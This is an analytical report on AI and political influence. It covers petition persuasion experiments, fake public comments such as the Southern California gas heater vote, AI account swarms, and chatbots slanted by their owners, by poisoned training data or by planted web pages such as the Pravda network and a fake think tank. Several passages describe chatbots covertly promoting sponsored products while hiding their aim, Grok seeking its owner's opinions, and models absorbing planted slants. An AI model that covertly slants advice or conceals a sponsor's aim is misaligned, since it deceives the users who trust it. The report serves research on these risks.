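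There is better evidence that AI can get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in conversations that lasted seven minutes on average. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to get updates from the organisation behind the petition.

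The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the second experiment were also 6.1 points more likely to give their charity earnings to the organisation behind the petition instead of another one.

In the second experiment, telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Letting the AI combine all of them raised signing by 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a set-up changed opinions and how much it raised signing. However, they compared only 15 set-ups in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

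The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, although opinions changed mostly among those who had not. A distrusted sponsor might therefore be able to find people who already agree with it on one question and get them to act, without changing anyone's mind. Their signatures would be real even if somebody later exposed the sponsor.

The experiments did not test a hidden sponsor, and signing a petition takes little effort. Participants were also paid to have the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle outside a study. If 1.7% of people replied, as in the American texting campaign, and they responded like participants in the second experiment, a million texts would bring about 3,300 extra signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not measure whether signers later persuaded their friends,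 which is the second step of the two-step flow.

### How far the messages spread

OpenAI rates the influence operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) devised before joining the company. The scale sorts operations into six categories by how far their messages travel beyond where they started.

| Category | How far the message spreads | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
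| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | Bogus Bylines' comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media report or repeat it | Bogus Bylines' articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

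Dark Clark is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, and NPR attributes the high rating to a political figure's public response. The two ratings for Bogus Bylines show how much editors can help an operation, since the same operators had much more success with articles than with comments.

A category is a poor guide to audience size. An article in a small online magazine can lift an operation to Category 4, while a video with a million views on one platform may leave it at Category 2. The scale also fits paid messengers badly. Nimmo counts a breakout when a prominent person unaffiliated with the operation repeats its message, but Tenet's commentators were paid by the operation, even if some of them did not know who was paying them.

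Nimmo did not design the scale to measure persuasion, because he thought investigators could not practically measure changes of opinion during an operation. In 2016, a Russian group secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas. Nimmo at first thought this was a success, but fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other. He could not tell whether the organisers had achieved their aim, because he did not know what it was.

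SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that the only rigorous test of influence is whether people behave differently than they would have without it. The published figures for Tenet, Bogus Bylines, the Burke Institute and Dark Clark don't meet that test. They partly measure reach, with counts such as views, articles and followers, but they don't compare people who saw the messages with similar people who didn't, so the messages' effect on opinion is unknown.

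The scale can also miss operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism, citing a campaign that Anthropic reported in April 2025. Anthropic then called for new ways to assess operations that build relationships instead of seeking attention. If an adviser privately passed a sponsor's argument to three officials, the scale would probably not register it. If the officials then changed a policy and investigators traced the change to the sponsor, the operation would go straight to Category 6.

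## Invented supporters and mass comments

*Astroturfing* means making an organised campaign look like the independent action of many ordinary people. It is named after AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because it imitates a grassroots movement. A sponsor that can't find enough real people to post its messages can invent people or use real people's names without their consent.

An invented supporter has no reputation, so people have little reason to trust any single one. Invented supporters influence people through their numbers. People treat the opinions of others as evidence of what is true or normal, which psychologists call *social proof*. This is often sensible. Suppose you have no idea whether a new bypass will cut traffic, and each of your neighbours has a 60% chance of being right about it. If one neighbour tells you that it will, the chance that it will is 60%. If ten neighbours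 who thought about it separately all agree, the chance rises to about 98%. But if one person wrote all ten opinions, the chance is still only 60%.

Officials draw a different conclusion from a crowd than the public does. A councillor who gets 500 emails against the bypass may think no better of the arguments but decide that voters dislike the road. To sway the councillor, a sponsor only has to get its invented supporters' emails into one inbox that somebody already reads, whereas swaying the public this way requires many people to notice those supporters.

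### Swarms of AI accounts

Platforms used to catch many fake accounts by spotting similar text posted at similar times. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI could let fake accounts avoid this pattern. It defines a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

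Such accounts could join existing communities and take part for months. One in a parents' group and another in a farmers' group might both argue against the same bill, each for reasons that suit its group. Anyone who belonged to both groups would think that very different people had reached the same conclusion. Schroeder and colleagues call this *synthetic consensus*. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones people respond to.

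Schroeder and colleagues say these harms may happen, depending on how platforms and governments respond. A swarm could shift public opinion only if a group of AI voices were more persuasive than one and enough people came across them.

### Whether several voices persuade better than one

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The scripted arguments were the same regardless of how many chatbots delivered them. The chatbots took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other.

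When the chatbots disagreed with the participant, a group of three moved the participant's opinion towards theirs by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. A single chatbot moved it 0.16 points the other way. Five chatbots did not do significantly better than one, perhaps because so much opposition made some people more resistant. The advantage of three over one also appeared when the topic was video games, but not when it was self-driving cars. Each condition had only about 30 participants, so repeating the experiment could easily give different numbers.

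People who faced several chatbots felt more pressure to agree, but they did not rate the chatbots' opinions as more informative. One participant said it was like "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Some of the pressure may have come from the program that hosted the discussion, which pointed out that the chatbots all agreed.

Everyone in the experiment knew that the chatbots were machines. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AIs as one source repeating itself. Readers would take agreement among invented citizens as evidence from separate people, so the experiment may understate how much a hidden swarm could influence someone who paid attention to it.

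*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people each had group chats with three AI agents. All three agents argued against some participants, only one argued against others, and for the rest the opposition grew from one agent to three. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents argued against the participant from the start. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences between these conditions were smaller and less consistent.

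This is weaker evidence for social proof than it seems. People who faced three opponents presumably also heard more opposing arguments, and no group talked with a single agent for comparison. The main measure of opinion change also counted movement in either direction. The participants' comments are more useful. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected them of coordinating and held their own view more firmly. A swarm would have to make its accounts sound different enough to avoid that suspicion.

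For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to show its posts to about a million people during ordinary Facebook use. They randomly varied whether a post appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Real users wrote all the comments, and few readers would have known the commenters.

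Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the organisation's link by 15%, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7.2%. So comments from two strangers can reduce support for a cause, and invented critics may be more useful to a sponsor than invented fans. But the critics would also draw attention to the post they criticised.

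Facebook users had to expand the post to read the comments, and only about three in a thousand did. If the comments cut donations by 7.2% among those people and had no effect on anyone else, average donations among everyone shown the post would fall by about 0.02%. These posts were adverts, though, and people probably read the comments more often under posts they care about. In Donati and Song's survey, 86% of people said they read comments on social media at least sometimes.

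### How many people fake accounts reach

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Gregory Eady and colleagues compared American users' survey answers with the Russian posts they could have seen, in a 2023 *Nature Communications* study. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers detected no effect of exposure on people's opinions or voting. The study covered one platform and could have missed small effects.

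Schroeder and colleagues accept this result but think that AI could help future campaigns do better, because human staff are expensive and slow and can test only a few messages. The researchers also note that the Russian campaign aimed to spread distrust as well as to change opinions. But the campaign's audience was narrow, and faster writing does not by itself widen an audience.

So far, fake accounts that use AI seem to have the same trouble. OpenAI described several such campaigns in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

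| Campaign | What the accounts did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely Chinese accounts, on American data centres | Posed as Americans and blamed AI for higher electricity bills | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| A network in several countries, on the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader | Commented mostly on the network's own articles | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post |
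| Likely Chinese accounts, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Posted memes and hashtags on several platforms | Fewer than ten views per YouTube video; at most 108 for a meme on the art site Pixiv |

None of these campaigns had trouble producing posts. The Argentine network's instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. The campaign against Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, was part of a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operators said platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts attacking her within days.

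A Russia-linked case shows how much a post's reach depends on the account that publishes it. Someone used a single ChatGPT prompt to write seven short posts, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. AI made the posts easy to write but did not supply the followers, so a swarm would have to spend time building an audience or buy accounts that already had one.

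The data centre campaign is the most relevant to AI politics. OpenAI believes the people running it worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used real news stories about electricity prices to argue that ordinary households were paying for AI. OpenAI needs data centres, so it would benefit if people associated opposition to them with China. Its finding that hardly anyone noticed the posts is easier to believe because it goes against that interest.

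OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and a good swarm would be among the hardest to catch. The Zurich accounts on Reddit went unnoticed for four months. OpenAI's threat reports are therefore better evidence about today's ordinary operators than about what the most capable AI could do. DiResta (2026) similarly argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion is still an open question.

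### Fake comments to officials before ChatGPT

Astroturfers who write to officials don't need followers. American agencies must usually invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and somebody has to process whatever arrives.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student had used software to submit 7.7 million opposing it under invented names. The commission went ahead with the repeal. There is little reason to think the fakes affected the decision, because the commission's majority had favoured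 repeal before the comments arrived and federal agencies are supposed to consider the content of comments rather than their number.

Many of the net neutrality comments repeated the same phrases, which helped investigators find them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that a language model could avoid this repetition. He submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. In a later test, people could not reliably tell them from human comments. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew his comments.

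Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner then tested whether elected politicians would reply to machine-written letters. In a field experiment published in 2023, they emailed about 7,000 state legislators more than 32,000 letters on political issues, some written by OpenAI's GPT-3 and the rest by students. The legislators replied to GPT-3's letters almost as often as to the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. A reply shows that an office believed a constituent wrote the letter, but not that the letter affected a vote. GPT-3 was much weaker than the models of 2026, so writing quality is unlikely to reveal a fake constituent now.

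### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

The best-known recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent almost 2,500 early deaths.

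Most items on the board's agenda attract only a few comments. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, more than 20,000 comments against these rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and did not answer questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, but this doesn't prove that the gas company paid for the campaign. Board members saw thousands of messages from apparent constituents and had no easy way to find out who was behind them.

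It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign, although the company offers it to clients for personalising messages.

It is also unclear how many of the comments were fake. One message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments, and only five replied, of whom two had sent their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five people were typical, the share of fakes could be from about 15% to 95%. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, the district would need almost a hundred replies, which would mean contacting more than 3,000 people at the same response rate.

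Many of the comments could be real. Clevinger says the company contacted over half a million people from its database of advocates, so 20,000 messages would be about one for every 25 people contacted. That is a higher response rate than the AI texting campaigns got from voters, but it is plausible for people who had supported campaigns before.

#### Whether the comments changed the vote

People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and *Planning Magazine* goes further, writing that they swayed it. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have a commercial reason to take credit.

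Board members had many other reasons to vote no. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents there worried about the cost of new appliances. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) adds that opponents, including the gas company, had wrongly described the rules as a ban.

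The vote would have gone the other way if two board members had switched sides, so the emails could have been decisive even if most members ignored them. The available evidence doesn't show that the emails changed two votes, but it makes this a more plausible case of political influence than any of the social media campaigns in OpenAI's reports, because the messages reached the people who were about to decide.

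### Other campaigns of 2025 and 2026

A campaign against air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area used far fewer messages. In a statement published in CleanTechnica's *advocates call for investigation into ai campaign* (2026), clean-air advocates say that board members received dozens of private emails, apparently from constituents, calling for studies of the rules' economic effects. The agency already does such studies. Takemura reports that the emails came through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI, and that ten people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* they had not written them.

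*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) revealed that Chevron had funded a group fighting rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. By then, regulators had recommended delaying the rules and the group had claimed victory. That claim is weak evidence of what caused the delay, but the timing shows that a campaign's funding can be exposed too late to matter.

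In North Carolina, CiviClick's platform sent mass emails in favour of a gas pipeline. Takemura reports that two county commissioners replied to what they thought were messages from constituents, and found that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

Asking the named senders whether they sent the messages works only when the names belong to real people. If a commissioner wrote to an invented constituent, an AI could answer, but the name and address would not match the electoral roll. A sponsor therefore risks being caught by one check or the other unless it finds real supporters who will confirm that they sent the messages.

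### If officials stop listening

One objection to this route is that the first few campaigns might work, but later ones would not. If 20,000 emails cost little more to send than 200, an official who knows this should give less weight to the number of emails. Messages from real constituents would then count for less too.

Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering ways to screen out comments that AI may have written. But AI authorship is the wrong thing to screen for, because the screening would miss a human-written letter sent under a stolen name and could block a real constituent who used a chatbot to write more clearly.

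Checking commenters' identities addresses the problem more directly. The Southern California district is considering a secure portal for comments. Identity checks would stop most invented and stolen names, but they would also discourage people who lack identification or fear reprisals for speaking publicly. They would not stop a real person from signing a letter that a sponsor wrote.

Losing the signal would affect sponsors differently. A company that wants to stop a new rule may benefit if officials no longer know what voters think, because uncertain officials often leave things as they are. But a company that needs officials to act, for example by approving a subsidy, gains nothing from messages they don't believe. Doubt about the messages can also hurt genuine opponents. Some of the Californians who objected to the heater rules were real people worried about their bills, and a board that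 wanted to pass the rules could have used the suspicious emails as an excuse to ignore those people.

Flooding is also the easiest version to notice. The 20,000 emails made the Southern California staff suspicious, but a few dozen plausible letters might not have. Even that many would have been unusual for a board used to getting almost none. Officials who learned to distrust floods might still be fooled by small campaigns. Such campaigns would suit a leading actor that wanted to change an obscure rule, because few genuine letters would contradict its own.

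Officials who stop trusting their inboxes will probably rely more on people they can meet or already know, such as mayors, union leaders and established lobbyists. Schroeder and colleagues expect something similar on social media, where users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and fame when feeds fill with AI posts.

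## Slanted advice from chatbots and writing tools

An official with too many emails to read may ask a chatbot to summarise them. The summary is an example of *embedded advice*, meaning suggestions, summaries or answers that a tool gives while the user is doing something else. Other examples are the phrase an email program offers to finish a sentence and the AI-written paragraph above the links on a search page.

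Texts from strangers fail mostly because people ignore them, and a fake account needs followers before anyone sees its posts. Chatbots and writing tools avoid both problems because people open them when they want something done. People also have reason to believe a chatbot's answer about a housing bill if it has already fixed their spreadsheet and found them the right form. A sponsor that can slant the answer benefits from that trust.

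Slanted advice suits a leading actor with a popular product and a poor reputation, such as a disliked technology company whose directions people still follow. But such a company has more to lose than an anonymous sponsor, since customers who catch it slanting one answer may doubt the rest.

### Slants that the owner sets

The owner of a chatbot can train it differently or, within minutes, change the instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users rarely see.

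On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began answering unrelated posts with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked only about a baseball player's earnings. A few months earlier, a South African court had dismissed the idea of such a genocide as imaginary. Musk, who grew up in the country, had made similar claims. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, to make it give a particular response on a political topic, but did not name the person. The company began publishing Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

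One insider was able to put a political message in front of a very large audience. The attempt failed within a day because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. If the insider's instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the replies for ordinary mistakes.

Outside testers would also struggle to find a narrow slant. If a chatbot slants one answer in a thousand, a tester who asks 500 varied questions has only about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one slanted answer, and would then have to tell it from a random error. Testers who already suspect a slant on a particular topic can do much better by asking about that topic repeatedly.

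Publishing a chatbot's instructions reveals a slant only if the slant comes from those instructions. In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and was looking for its owner's. If that is right, a chatbot can repeat its owner's politics without being instructed to, and investigators would find no such instruction.

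### Material that outsiders plant

A sponsor without a popular tool of its own can publish pages and hope that other companies' tools repeat them. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a new page can reach users within hours, usually with a link. Companies can also train their next models on the page. That takes months, but the chatbot may then repeat the claim without citing any source.

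Ordinary state media provide the best evidence that training data can carry a political slant. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also found Chinese state media in public training data and ran experiments training models on it. Commercial models give more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

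A government that controls a country's press can fill a language with text in its favour, but other sponsors have to add their text to a web written mostly by other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that well under 1% of their attempts to plant text on other people's pages would end up in training data, though on the scale of the web this could still be a lot of text. They also trained small models on data containing traces of slanted text, and the models picked up the slant. Later training on how to respond to users weakened it, leaving about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the larger ones. These models were all tiny by commercial standards, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

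#### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian articles in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model, cites investigations that counted more than 190 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators think the articles are mainly meant to end up in AI training data, because they seem to do little to attract human readers. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* quotes John Mark Dougan, a propagandist based in Moscow, telling a conference there in 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

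Researchers disagree about how far this has worked. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Axios covered the result in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

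A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 questions based on the network's claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Another 8% or so cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The paper criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

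The 5% figure is also uncertain. Each question accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, so one or two questions that the chatbots handled badly could have produced most of the 21 bad answers. Google's Gemini gave 14 of those 21, so a study with a different mix of chatbots could have reported a noticeably higher or lower rate.

Almost all the questions that led chatbots to the Pravda sites were about narrow claims that reliable outlets had not covered, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*. When a chatbot searches for a claim and finds only pages from the people who invented it, it has little else to base an answer on. Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's report, also argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that propaganda exploits these gaps, so the two sides disagree mostly about how common the problem is and how much of it is deliberate.

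A sponsor has little reason to care whether its pages changed the model or were just the only ones available, so it can choose a subject that nobody else has written about. For example, a company that wants to change a procurement rule could publish the only detailed explanation of the rule on the web. Few people will ever ask a chatbot about the rule, but they may include the officials who will decide whether to change it.

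Developers can exclude sites from a model's training data once they know which ones to avoid. *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, reports removing the Pravda network's sites. This is much harder when the sites are new or when a respectable publication has already repeated their claims.

A later test suggests that chatbots handle planted falsehoods better than many people feared. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots, which debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

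The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse. Google's debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. People who search for something get these summaries whether or not they want them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. In one such answer, from a chatbot rather than a search summary, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as fact and didn't say that it could find no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped.

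#### The Hanover Institute

The Pravda sites spread claims that a fact-checker can show to be false, while the Hanover Institute for Public Policy mostly relied on selection and emphasis. The institute looks like an American think tank, but Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the production company Piro created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". The International Burke Institute, a similar fake think tank run by Russian operators, promoted itself mainly to human readers on social media.

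According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), the institute published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days of August 2026. All but one headline opened with a question, much like one someone might type into a chatbot. Piro's contract was worth about $1 million, so each report cost roughly $8,000 if the money paid for nothing else.

The reports cite real sources, including the World Bank and Amnesty International, but present them selectively. When human rights organisations have concluded that Israel is committing genocide or apartheid, 20 of the reports note that no court has reached a verdict on the claim. Another 55 attribute figures for deaths or aid to "a party to the events", whichever side the figures came from. The Guardian found that the reports give readers the impression that little about Gaza can be established. Some reports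 don't follow the Israeli government's line, and others make fair points. For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the Hanover Institute asked ChatGPT 20 questions about an antisemitic conspiracy theory and reported that it refuted the theory every time.

A chatbot that checks each sentence for accuracy would find little to reject in such material, just as someone who checks each station on the slanted railway map would find that it exists.

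American law requires companies that act for a foreign government to disclose it, and every page of the institute's site has a notice at the bottom. But a chatbot can repeat an argument without the notice, so readers may not see who sponsored it. Responsible Statecraft reports that chatbots often cite other websites from the same Israeli campaign without mentioning who paid for them.

It is unclear how much the campaign has changed what chatbots tell people. When the Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research by the Hanover Institute, the chatbot linked to four reports but warned of "significant controversy" over the institute's funding and purpose. However, journalists had already exposed the institute, and ordinary users would ask about Gaza without naming it. The firm of Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, runs seven older websites in the same campaign. Axios' *Trump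 alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale's team says popular AI systems use information from the sites, but that the team would not publish its data. Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The news site Drop Site had more success with Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini.

Nick Cleveland-Stout investigated the institute for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank. He believes the campaign is changing chatbots' answers but not public opinion. American sympathy for Israel kept falling in 2026, though it might have fallen further without the campaign. Still, Gaza is a poor subject for this method because most Americans who ask a chatbot about it already have a view and have seen plenty of other coverage.

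#### The fake video of James Talarico

A breaking story creates a data void even on a well-known subject. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video on X in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the 2024 Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

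The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The search summary cited sources that did not mention the claim. The month before, both companies had announced safeguards for the election.

Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) came out the same day and included a statement from Zyon Lewis, whose identity the video had used, that he was not the man in it. A chatbot that searches the web can find such articles once they are published, so the dangerous period may last only a day or two. That is of little use to a sponsor that wants a lasting change of opinion, but it could be enough in the last days of a campaign.

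Nobody has published how many voters saw the chatbots' answers, and the figure could be far below 850,000. But people who ask a chatbot about a rumour have usually heard it already and want to know whether it is true, so a "yes" could do more damage than another view of the video. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks that Storm-1516, the group behind the video, may have benefited from the chatbots by accident.

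### What slanted tools do to their users

These cases show that tools can give slanted answers, but not how those answers affect people. Experiments can measure the effect by assigning some people to use a slanted tool.

#### Writing assistants

In an early experiment, published in 2023 as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences and favoured one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant critical of social media had an effect of about the same size in the other direction.

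Some of that could be laziness, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than writing a sentence. But a survey afterwards found that the participants' own opinions had also shifted towards the assistant's side, though by much less than their posts. Most did not notice the assistant was slanted. GPT-3 was a weak model by the standards of 2026, and few people have strong feelings about whether social media is good for society.

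Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since repeated the test in two experiments with 2,582 participants, covering more political subjects, including standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of both the slant and its effect on them. People who read similar arguments in a plain list changed their views less than people who received them as suggestions while writing. Perhaps people who type out an argument, or accept it into their own paragraph, come to think of it as theirs.

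Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither group was measurably less influenced. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, by contrast, a few sentences of warning roughly halved the effect of a chatbot's arguments. A person in a debate can use a warning to look for holes in the other side's case, whereas someone writing an essay is trying to build a case and can use the assistant's next sentence whatever its source.

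#### Biased chatbots

Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to political advice in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave each person a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no added slant. In one task, participants discussed subjects most of them knew little about, such as zoning rules for blocks of flats. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it.

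In both tasks, the slanted chatbots moved people's answers in the direction of the slant, including the answers of people from the opposite party. The conservative chatbot steered the budget discussion away from schools and welfare and towards safety and veterans. People who noticed the slant moved about as much as those who didn't, while people who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

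Dividing participants among three chatbots and two parties left only about 50 people in each group, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and told it to take a strongly partisan position. A company would probably use a lighter slant, which would persuade less but attract less attention.

The mayor's task is the more worrying of the two because participants could change the budget without changing their values. A mayor who cares about both schools and policing could move money from schools to policing because the chatbot talked mostly about policing, and still feel that the decision was their own.

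#### Hidden promotion

In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the slant benefited a seller. The 2,012 participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the tool promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
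| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them while hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The score is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.)

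Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to promote certain books did. The instructed chatbot had more influence than the search page, and it kept almost half of that advantage when it hid its aim (18.3 of 38.8 points). Only 14.6% of people who used the chatbot with the hidden aim said they had noticed any bias.

The chatbots' conversations also show how advice can be slanted without false statements, since the chatbots rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books warmly in nearly every conversation. The practices most closely associated with a person choosing a sponsored book were raising doubts about the other books and describing them in a few flat words. When a chatbot argued openly, it described a sponsored book in 67 more words on average than another book. The researchers did not assign these practices at random, so the association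 could partly reflect differences among the people the chatbots were talking to.

A slanted political briefing would give one option three paragraphs and its rival a line and a half. Readers can correct for this by asking what is missing, but that is hard for people who consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject.

The effects would probably be smaller in politics, because participants knew nothing about most of the books, while voters have parties, neighbours and years of earlier opinions to rely on. All of these experiments measured people during or soon after a single session. An eight-week test of covert persuasion in ordinary use found a far smaller effect.

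### Officials who use chatbots

A slanted tool could influence politics even with few users, if they included influential people such as politicians. Some politicians have said that they consult chatbots, and others have had to admit it.

In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the opposite view might be right. After criticism, his spokesperson said he did not share sensitive information with the chatbots.

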